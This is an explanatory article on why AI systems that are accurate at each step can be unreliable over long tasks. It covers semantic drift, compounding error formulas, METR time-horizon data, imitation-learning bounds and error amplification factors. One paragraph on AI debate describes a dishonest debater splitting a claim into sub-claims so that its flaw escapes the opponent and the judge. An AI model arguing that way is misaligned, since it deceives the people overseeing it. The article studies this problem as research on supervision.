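# Semantic drift and error amplification: why AI systems that are accurate at each step can be unreliable over long work

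## What the worry is and the terms it uses

An AI system writes text, code or analysis in small steps, and much of what it uses at each step is its own earlier output. Over long work, the meaning can gradually shift from where it started, which is called semantic drift, or an early mistake can do more damage as later steps build on it, which is called error amplification. The worry is that a system can be right at almost every step and still reach a badly wrong conclusion. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is and whether better models will solve it.

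Suppose a company that sells tax software asks an AI system why it is losing customers. The company counts a customer as "churned" if they do not renew at the end of the year. Early in the work, the system needs a list of churned customers, so it queries the database for people who have not logged in for 30 days. By summer, this plausible substitute includes nearly every loyal customer, because people use tax software for a few weeks in spring and then not again until the next year. The system makes no mistakes after the query. It correctly finds that the number of people on the list jumped in May and that the company raised its prices in April, so it recommends reversing the increase. A reviewer who checked any one of these later steps would find it sound, but the recommendation is worthless because it relies on the wrong list of customers.

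The company is invented, but *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the same mistake as a representative failure of AI systems that work with databases. A user asks for churned users without defining the term, and the system applies "no login in 30 days" instead of the organisation's own definition. The paper also describes an early table that leaves out the filter for deleted records, which inflates every analysis that reuses the table.

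Mathematics has a cleaner version of the same problem, because a machine can check all the later steps. In a proof assistant, people or AI systems write definitions and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program checks every inference. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, describes a formal version of a conjecture about four-dimensional spheres that left out the condition that the spaces be Hausdorff (roughly, that any two points have some room between them). The omission let in spaces that the conjecture was never about, which led to a counterexample that refuted the statement as written but had no bearing on the conjecture. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of such formal statements, calls this a misformalization, meaning a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one.

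The hazard is much older than computers. Euler's formula for flat-sided solids is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) points out that the total is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside, so whether the theorem is true depends on how broadly "polyhedron" is defined. That paper, a polemic, concludes that a perfect proof of a corrupted statement is only noise. This is fair as a judgment of the corrupted statement, but people can find such faults and repair them, as *h1* did by auditing its own benchmark.

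### How a model builds on its own output

A language model is a program that takes in some text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write, the system picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. By the thousandth token, the model is working from the user's question plus 999 tokens of its own. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, write this as

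ŷₜ = f(x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, f is the model, and the hats mark the model's own outputs as opposed to the correct ones. In the standard training they analyse, the model predicts each step from correct earlier steps. In use it gets the hats.

In this procedure, the model cannot change a token once it is written, although it can write a correction later. *Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) links token-by-token writing, which needs no outline, to an excessive focus on local coherence, in which each sentence follows well from the last but the text as a whole loses its structure. The paper describes models that are now several generations old. Current systems often write a plan first, but the plan is also model output, and a mistake in it carries over into everything that follows.

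A model's context is the text it receives at a given moment, including the user's instructions, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. The context window is the hard limit on how much text the context can hold. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write out long reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this reasoning a "chain of thought".

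Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each turn, the model reads its context and takes an action, such as running a query, and the result goes into the context for the next turn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents make plans and handle tasks with uncertain outcomes, with little or no human oversight. Tool results matter because they bring in information that the model did not make up, but they do not guarantee a correct answer. The system in the tax example had real customer data at every turn, but it had queried for the wrong thing, so the data matched the query without answering the right question.

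### Steps, chains and fragile conclusions

A step is one unit of work whose output later steps use, such as a line of reasoning, an edit, a tool call or a model's whole turn. Local accuracy is how often a single step is correct when its inputs are correct. A test of local accuracy gives the system correct inputs and grades the output, so it doesn't measure how the system handles bad inputs, such as a faulty list of customers. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish error measured after correct earlier steps from error measured after the model's own earlier steps.

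A chain is a sequence of steps in which each step uses the outputs of earlier ones. Keeping a running total of fifty numbers is a chain, though it involves no new ideas, while looking up fifty unrelated facts is not. Recursive generalisation is more ambitious because the system draws new conclusions from conclusions that it, or an earlier model, has already drawn. A small example is inferring why customers left from one's own inference about who left, and a large one is a research programme in which each result rests on the previous one.

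Error amplification is the growth of an early error's effect as later steps build on it, as opposed to errors merely adding up. If each step multiplies the error it inherits by 1.1, the error is about 117 times its original size after fifty steps. If the factor is 0.9, about half a percent of the error is left. If it is exactly 1, the error stays the same size, and fifty equal errors add up to fifty times one of them. Li and colleagues define a similar amplification factor for language models, summing over all the routes by which an error at one step can reach the last. This calculation applies less well when the error is a wrong definition, which has no obvious size. In that case, the number of conclusions that depend on the error grows.

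Epistemic fragility is a condition in which conclusions can be badly wrong even though each step looks sound and nothing in the output shows the fault. The nearest formal idea comes from research on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue before a human judge, who needs to check only a small piece of the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address a known weakness of debate, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the honest opponent cannot find the flaw, even when both sides know that one exists. Their remedy requires stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not have large effects on the truth of the main claim. They argue that where human judgement is fuzzy, one should distrust an argument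 that depends very precisely on many imprecise parts.

Two points from this apply to the general worry. First, a fragile argument can still be correct. The debate protocol rejects some correct arguments because it has no way to separate them from incorrect ones that are equally unstable. Second, the problem can arise without anyone cheating. The debate literature assumes an opponent who builds the confusing argument on purpose, but in the tax example an innocent shortcut is enough.

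Fragility also depends on who is checking and how. A verifier is anything that checks a step or result, such as a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person. The tax analysis would pass a step-by-step review but fail if someone called the sales department to ask how many people had renewed.

### What "semantic drift" has meant

Researchers use "semantic drift" for different things and measure it against different standards. Spataru and colleagues noticed this inconsistency and proposed a definition for a single text, which drifts when it moves away from the subject set by the prompt and becomes less relevant, coherent or truthful as it goes on. They measure drift against facts about the world, so a biography that opens with true facts and ends with invented ones has drifted. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes a variant in which a model's reasoning gradually departs from its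 task as the model drops constraints or reinterprets variables.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, study repeated rewriting, in which each output becomes the next input, as in the children's game. They measure drift against the original text, so a faithful copy of a false report has not drifted. In one of their chains of translations between English and Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined for losing his load became one about compensation for a small car.

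An older use of "semantic drift" comes from work on training programs to talk to each other. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, define it as the use of messages in ways inconsistent with their original meanings, and they show how it can arise with a toy game. One program sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". A second program reads the message and pushes a button. Both earn a reward that depends only on the shape and the button, so a pair that consistently uses "push red" to mean blue earns as much as a pair that uses English properly. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) argued earlier that such drift should be expected whenever the reward is not about language. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, sort it into structural, semantic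 and pragmatic kinds. Linguists use "semantic drift" for historical changes in meaning, such as a specific word becoming general.

Semantic drift, in a definition that covers most of these senses, is the gradual or sudden departure of a text's meaning or truth from its starting point as generation or rewriting goes on. The tax example involves two of the older senses, since a word changed its use and the analysis became false as a result. *LGMT* (2026), a paper on testing the reasoning of language models, gives a small example of the same failure. "My car has four wheels" implies that I own a car. If "vehicle" replaces "car" in the premise, the conclusion no longer follows, though a quick reader might not notice the change.

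*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) uses "drift" in a purely mathematical sense, which can cause confusion. There it means the expected change, from one step of reasoning to the next, in the probability that the model's current answer is correct. Drift in this sense is good when it is positive.

### Where outputs become inputs

Model output turns into model input in four places, and the chances of catching a mistake differ between them.

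When a model writes a single text, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. The original question normally stays in that context, so the model can in principle refer back to it.

In a chain of rewrites, a model translates, edits or summarises a text and then works from the new version. This also happens in ordinary agent work: when a session nears the limit of the context window, some systems have the model summarise the history and start again from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes apparent later. If the summary in the tax example read "identified churned customers", the model would no longer see the 30-day rule.

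When agents work together, one model often uses another's report as evidence. In a common arrangement, a lead agent hands out tasks to sub-agents. Anthropic describes sub-agents that work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the lead agent receives the conclusion but little of what it rests on. Mohamed and colleagues point out that such designs assume that passing information back and forth preserves it.

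Mistakes can pass from one generation of models to the next because developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of this: synthetic data (artificially generated training material) and distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Mistakes inherited this way are probably the hardest to trace, because they are spread through the new model's numerical settings rather than written in a document that someone could reread.

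### Four claims to test

No single author makes the whole argument. Its parts come from separate research on debate, language drift, agent benchmarks, and the mathematics of how errors propagate. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) comes close to the core of the argument in suggesting that even coherent intermediate steps may lead to logical drift as reasoning gets deeper. The combined worry consists of four claims.

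1. Errors accumulate over a long chain, even when local accuracy is high.
2. Errors grow as well as add, because later steps build on earlier mistakes.
3. The resulting faults are hard to see locally, by checking one step at a time.
4. Scaling (larger models, more training, longer reasoning) does not remove them.

Errors accumulate almost as a matter of arithmetic if a run needs every step to be right and nothing is repaired, but how often real work is like that is an open question. The usual summary figure is the horizon length, the number of steps at which the chance of a fully correct run falls to a chosen level, typically 50%. The claim that errors grow is stronger, and it could be false even where errors accumulate, since some procedures shrink the errors they inherit. One proposed mechanism for growth is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to err more when its context contains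 its own earlier errors.

If faults were easy to see locally, neither accumulation nor growth would matter much, because a verifier could catch each mistake as it appeared. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant checks every inference, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that accepting a proof does not establish that the formal statement captures the informal one. Taking a vote among several models, or several attempts by the same model, does not remove correlated errors, which are errors the attempts share.

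Whether the worry is temporary depends on the claim about scaling. A skeptic can accept everything else and reply that each new model makes fewer mistakes per step and notices more of those it makes, so failures appear only in increasingly long tasks. But Wang and colleagues argue that stronger base models alone are unlikely to fix the main failures and that agents need better planning and memory. Part of the disagreement is about what kind of error remains as models improve. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between repeated runs. Repeating the task can average out this variation, but it can't remove a consistent error, such as a wrong 30-day rule that every run adopts.

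## How small error rates per step add up over a long task

The claim that errors accumulate rests on a short calculation. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step is right, each step is right with probability p regardless of what came before, and mistakes are never repaired. The probability that all n steps are right is then pⁿ. A system that is right 99% of the time at each step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000.

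The horizon length comes from the same equation. Set pⁿ equal to the success rate s that the user will accept, take logarithms of both sides, and solve for n:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Local accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

For small error rates, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a system that makes a tenth as many mistakes can work ten times as long. If a user needs a 99% chance of success, the run can be only about 1/69 as long as it could be with a 50% chance.

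### Two readings of the same formula

In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, are doomed on long outputs. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) restates this argument before disputing it.

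*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to work out the local accuracy needed for a given horizon. Doubling a horizon of 69 steps requires raising local accuracy from 99% to about 99.5%, and doubling it again requires about 99.75%. On a test of single steps, progress appears to slow, with a gain of half a point and then a quarter of a point, but the length of work the system can finish doubles each time.

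Both readings are algebraically correct. LeCun holds the error rate fixed and lets the task grow, so any error rate above zero eventually leads to failure. Sinha and colleagues instead let accuracy improve while holding the success rate fixed. In practice, reliability depends on whether error rates fall faster than the tasks people assign get longer, and the formula doesn't show how hard the next tenfold reduction in error will be.

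The 1% error per token in the usual illustration is far too high for a good model, at least if "error" means one that makes the final answer wrong. A model that reaches the right answer 90% of the time after writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning makes such an error about once every 95,000 tokens. Either far fewer than 1% of its tokens are wrong, or most of its wrong tokens do no lasting harm.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

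Sinha and colleagues acknowledge their simplifying assumptions that steps succeed independently and at a constant rate, and that the model never corrects itself. The calculation also works best when only one path counts as correct.

The chance that a run has no errors is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) use this product in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*, and it is valid whether or not errors are independent. Multiplying each step's average accuracy over all runs can be far off when errors are not independent. Suppose each of 100 steps is right in 99% of runs. If errors are independent, 37% of runs have no errors. If the errors all fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% have none, and if every run contains exactly one error, no run is error-free. The average number of errors per run is one in all three cases.

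The horizon can also shift greatly if the error rate changes during the task. If the rate starts at 0.01% and rises by 0.01 percentage points at each step, the 50% horizon is about 117 steps, compared with 6,931 if the rate stays at 0.01%. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell during a run in their own experiments. If the rate instead starts at 10% and falls to 10% divided by the step number, so that it is 5% at the second step and 1% at the tenth, the chance of a clean run is about 47% after a thousand steps and still about 24% after a million.

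When a system can repair its mistakes, its chance of being on track levels off above zero instead of continuing to fall. If a system goes wrong with probability 1% at each step and, once wrong, notices and repairs the fault with probability 20% at each step, its chance of being on track settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the run. With a repair chance of 0.1%, it settles at about 9%. The churn analysis at the tax company would have been near the bottom of this range, because nothing after the faulty query looked wrong enough to prompt a second look. Some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be repaired.

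Many tasks have more than one acceptable path. A proof can use a different lemma, and a program can sort a list in a dozen ways, so a step that departs from the reference solution may not be a mistake. The error rate in the formula must therefore be the chance of leaving every acceptable path, which is smaller than the chance of doing something unexpected and much harder to measure. Some work also tolerates partial failure. A system with 99% accuracy that is asked for fifty unrelated facts has only a 61% chance of getting them all right, but it will get 49.5 right on average.

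Arbuzov and colleagues direct their criticism at the idea that every token carries the same risk. On their account, a small share of tokens decides whether a text stays correct. These "key tokens" include factual claims, logical operators and references back to earlier material, while grammar and context largely settle the rest. With k key tokens among n, an error rate a on the key tokens and a much smaller rate b on the others, they write

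P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The chance that a long text is correct depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the text's length, n. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, with an error rate of 1% on key tokens and no errors elsewhere. If k is the square root of n, there are 100 key tokens and the text is correct 37% of the time. If k is the natural logarithm of n, there are about nine key tokens and the text is correct 91% of the time. If k stops growing at some point, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of real decisions, adding length beyond that point doesn't make an error more likely.

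The paper's evidence does not establish that k grows more slowly than n, which remains a hypothesis. Its main measurement is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share stays fixed, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length. The example would then have 900 key tokens, and the text would be correct about once in 8,500 attempts. Reliability would still decay exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

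The paper's stronger objection is that models often correct themselves partway through, with later tokens revising an earlier interpretation. The essayist Gwern pointed out in 2023 that such self-correction is incompatible with an error that can only increase. But the paper also describes failures in which a model gets a key token wrong, does not correct it, and continues with fluent text that fits the mistake. Having fewer dangerous tokens makes these failures less frequent but no easier to see.

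### A different limit, on how much fits in one pass

Wan and colleagues study multi-hop questions, which require finding several facts in sequence. Their example is a question about the birth date of the lead actor in the film directed by the person who wrote *Dune*. A model has to find the writer, then the film, then the actor, then the date, usually among a lot of irrelevant text.

They argue that accuracy can collapse even before errors have much chance to accumulate, because a single pass through the model produces an output that can carry only so much information. Let C be the capacity of the output in bits, and β the number of bits needed to settle the answer. Fano's inequality, a standard result that ties the chance of error to the uncertainty that remains, then gives a ceiling. When all the possible answers are about equally likely,

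accuracy ≤ (C + 1) / β,

with a maximum of 1. If C is 200 bits, a task that needs 201 can still reach perfect accuracy, and a task that needs 402 can reach at most 50%. The paper calls the point where the ceiling starts to drop an "accuracy cliff". It models β as a base cost plus a term that grows in proportion to the length of the context and exponentially with the number of hops.

Accuracy followed the predicted curves in tests on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but the theorem is less closely connected to real questions than these results suggest. If the documents in the context determine the answer, the remaining uncertainty is mathematically zero, so the bound permits perfect accuracy. The exponential growth with hops comes from the paper's choice of formula for β, not from Fano's inequality. The match with these two small models is therefore evidence that the curves usefully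 describe overload, but weaker evidence for a law that applies to all language models.

The proposed remedy is to ask one simple question at a time and rewrite the query after each answer. This keeps each pass under the ceiling but turns one hard step into a chain of simpler ones. Five sub-questions at 95% accuracy each give 77% accuracy overall, so splitting a task is worthwhile only if it makes each step accurate enough to offset the added chances of error.

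### When one mistake leads into unfamiliar territory

Researchers in imitation learning worked on the same problem before language models existed. In the simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, a program learns to copy an expert from recordings of what the expert did in each situation. Pretraining a language model on human text is similar. But the recordings cover only the situations the expert got into, so recordings of an expert driver rarely show a car half off the road.

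*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, 2010) calculates how much these mistakes can add up. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in situations like those in the recordings, and each wrong action adds a penalty of at most one. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is about εT. That mistake may put the learner in a situation the recordings don't cover, where in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Since there can be up to T of those steps, the total extra penalty can grow as εT². With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, independent mistakes would add a penalty of 0.1 on average. If every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the average rises to around 5, and the paper's general upper bound is 10.

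The quadratic bound is more serious than pⁿ because it includes the damage that follows the first error, as well as how soon that error is likely to occur. It is a worst case, however, and a learner that can recover from its errors does much better.

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a way to teach recovery from errors, with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the training data, retrains the learner, and repeats. The extra loss falls to roughly uεT, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If errors are easy to undo, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the task's length. If one error can ruin the whole task, u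 can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns. DAgger works by giving the learner practice in recovering, so it helps little where recovery is impossible.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra reopened the question in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They found that plain copying can do far better than the quadratic bound suggests if training uses logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Language models train on the same loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall is at most on the order of

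R · log(|Π|) / m,

where R is the range of the total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner considers, and m is the number of complete demonstrations. The length of the run does not appear.

Length can still affect the result through R or Π, so three conditions must hold. First, the total reward has to stay within a fixed range. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with length, and the shortfall grows in proportion to length rather than quadratically. Second, the set of policies must not become more complex as runs get longer. This is true if the learner applies one rule at every step, but not if it needs a separate rule for each. Third, the set has to contain the expert's policy. Under these conditions, a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule, so the error per step, which Ross and Bagnell had treated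 as given, shrinks as length increases.

Foster and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, interactive correction methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this. Their result is probably the best theoretical argument against the idea that imitation must fail over long runs. It is less clear how far the result applies to today's agents. A person who writes a report knows things they don't write down, so the model may have no available policy that matches the writer's. The theorem also assumes demonstrations as long as the task, and recordings of complete, month-long projects are much scarcer than paragraphs.

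### Testing a constant error rate on AI agents

The most extensive data on how success falls with task length come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do software tasks, times them, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

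The time horizon is measured in human working time, which stands in for the number of steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the figure measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. The tasks are also supposed to be chains of dependent steps, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

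Horizons have grown very fast. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes, and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, is 2 hours 17 minutes. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said the interval was so wide because the best models had nearly saturated the test. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times.

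METR published its newest figures, from a set with longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original study found a doubling time of about seven months. If each model failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, an increase in the horizon from 4 minutes to 40 hours would mean that the rate had fallen from about 16% to about 0.03%. So far, the optimistic reading of the formula has described progress better than LeCun's.

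Most human times in the new set are estimates, so the individual time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

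AI systems also do worse on ordinary work than on test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the comparison involves different kinds of task and depends on extrapolation. But noise is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on the work its employees assign them than on METR's original, easily checked tasks.

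The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest model of these data. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work is always the same. Forethought's web version of the paper gives one rationale, that a task is a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt. The model is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon becomes a half-life, as with a radioactive atom, and an agent that has survived three hours is as likely to get through the next hour as one that has just started.

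The model predicts the horizon for any success rate from the 50% horizon alone. The 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1.4% of it. GPT-5's 50% horizon, or half-life, is 137 minutes, so it should succeed 80% of the time on 44-minute tasks and 99% of the time on two-minute tasks. Ord called the evidence only suggestive and offered the model partly as a baseline for measuring departures from it.

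Other analysts soon found departures from a constant hazard rate. They fitted Weibull curves, S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^κ), where b sets the scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. They succeed more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter tasks.

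The difference is large for very long and very short tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant rate predicts 6% success on 160-hour tasks, while a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6 predicts 20%. For 99% success, a constant rate allows tasks of up to 35 minutes, while the Weibull curve allows only about two minutes. An agent that can do a week's work half the time might therefore be unfit to do ten minutes of unsupervised work where failure would have serious consequences. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so nobody has tested this prediction properly.

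### Why a mixture of tasks decays more slowly

A falling hazard rate may only reflect differences between tasks, even though it seems to show that agents become more dependable as they get into a task.

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, with a constant hazard within each kind. Its half-life is one hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones. Average success across both kinds falls to 50% at about three hours. A single half-life of three hours would predict 2.5% success at 16 hours, but the agent succeeds 25% of the time because it still completes half the easy tasks. At short lengths, nearly all the failures come from hard tasks. At greater lengths, the hard tasks contribute almost no successes, so the average declines at the slower rate of the easy ones.

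This holds for any mixture. If the hazard rate λ varies between tasks, average success at length t is the average of exp(−λt), which is never lower than the exponential curve for the average λ. The apparent hazard falls with t at a rate equal to the variance of λ among the attempts that are still succeeding, so it stops falling only when those attempts all have the same λ. If λ follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, the average curve is a power law, even though success on each task decays exponentially.

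METR's data contain direct signs of such a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally gives each task six runs. If each run had been a fair coin flip, all six results would have matched on about 3% of tasks, not two-thirds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Its preferred statistical model gives each task its own difficulty and allows the results of repeated runs on a task to be correlated.

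They also found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Tasks of 30 minutes are hardly harder than tasks of two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. A constant hazard per minute can't produce this plateau. Under that assumption, an agent with 90% success at two minutes would have about 21% at 30 minutes, because the longer task contains fifteen times as many chances to fail. Human minutes are therefore a poor substitute for steps, and the error rate per step could still be constant even if a constant rate per minute fits the data badly.

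*Within-task hazards of AI agents* concludes that comparing success across tasks of different lengths cannot separate a hazard that changes within a task from differences between tasks. Ord had noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper that averaging exponential curves would make the overall hazard appear to fall, and demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s. Even if agents grew slightly more error-prone with every step, the curve across all tasks would still flatten if the tasks differed enough. To distinguish changes within a task from differences between tasks, researchers need records of individual runs that show where the first error occurred and how the agent performed after it.

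## When an early error grows and when it fades

Counting errors, as the pⁿ model does, leaves out what a mistake does after it happens. The simplest way to include this uses two numbers:

new error = a × old error + ε

Each step multiplies the error it inherits by a and adds a fresh error ε. Suppose the chain starts with no error and ε is 0.01 at every step. If a is 0.9, the total levels off at 0.1, where each step removes as much error as it adds. If a is 1, the errors add up to 0.5 after 50 steps. If a is 1.1, the total after 50 steps is about 11.6.

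The factor a also determines how much a more accurate system gains. Suppose the work becomes useless once the total error reaches 1.

| Factor a | Steps until useless, ε = 0.01 | Steps until useless, ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | never | never |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | about 25 | about 48 |

When errors only add up, a system with a tenth of the error can work ten times as long, as in the pⁿ model. When they grow by 10% a step, the same improvement adds only about 23 steps, and the next tenfold improvement adds about 24. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that checking each step can reduce the new error it introduces, and that going back to an earlier state can limit the damage from a series of bad steps. Neither method guarantees that inherited errors shrink.

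### Why some steps shrink errors

Whether an early error grows or fades depends a lot on the task. A standard way to compute the square root of 2 is to repeatedly replace a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. If a slip changes the guess to 1.5, the next two guesses are 1.41667 and 1.414216, and the second is correct to five decimal places. In a running total, an error of 5 stays the same size as more numbers are added. With repeated squaring, a number that starts 1% too high is about 2% too high after one squaring and more than 26,000 times too large after ten.

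The square-root method recovers because every step uses the original number, 2, as well as the previous guess. In the tax example, no later step went back to the company's definition of a churned customer, so nothing corrected the list.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of such chains, treating reasoning as a series of sub-questions and answers. To find 7 × 26, for example, a system can compute 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and finally 140 + 42 = 182. If it writes 15 instead of 14, the final answer is 192, so an error of 1 has grown to 10. The same slip in 7 × 6 would change the answer by only 1.

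The worst case in this theory depends on two numbers. The first, φ, is the most an answer can move when its question moves by one unit. The second, δ, is the most a new question can move when all the earlier questions and answers move by one unit. Usually φδ plays the role of a. The mismatch then stays bounded if φδ is below 1, grows in proportion to the number of steps if it equals 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

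When φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, an early error can grow even if their product is below 1. A new question can inherit the error in an old question directly, without the error passing through an answer that would have shrunk it. With φ at 0.5 and δ at 1.5, the product is 0.75, but the worst-case amplification over 20 steps is about 1,700.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the final loss can be as large as the scoring allows even when all the model's answers are within a tiny distance of the truth and it would get the last sub-question exactly right after correct steps. This can happen if the model's answers, the rule for choosing the next question, or the scoring can change abruptly. The result is close to a proof that epistemic fragility is possible. The proof uses worst-case examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But abrupt changes are common in ordinary work. For example,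 a rule that rejects every application scoring below 50 would reject one that scores 49.9 and accept one that scores 50.1.

### The amplification factor for a language model

The amplification factor of Li and colleagues is a way to measure *a* in real models. It is built from the input Jacobian, which measures how much the output of step *t* changes when the output of an earlier step *i* changes slightly. In the multiplication example, this would be 10 for the first partial product and 1 for the second. A language model's output is a long list of numbers, so the Jacobian is a matrix, written Jᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾. Its spectral norm, ‖Jᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change.

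An error at step 1 can reach step 3 directly, or it can first distort step 2, which then distorts step 3. The amplification factor from step i to step t adds up all such routes:

ρᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = ‖Jᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾‖ + Σₖ ‖Jₖ⁽ᵗ⁾‖ · ρᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾,

where k runs over the steps between i and t, and each norm is the largest value over all inputs.

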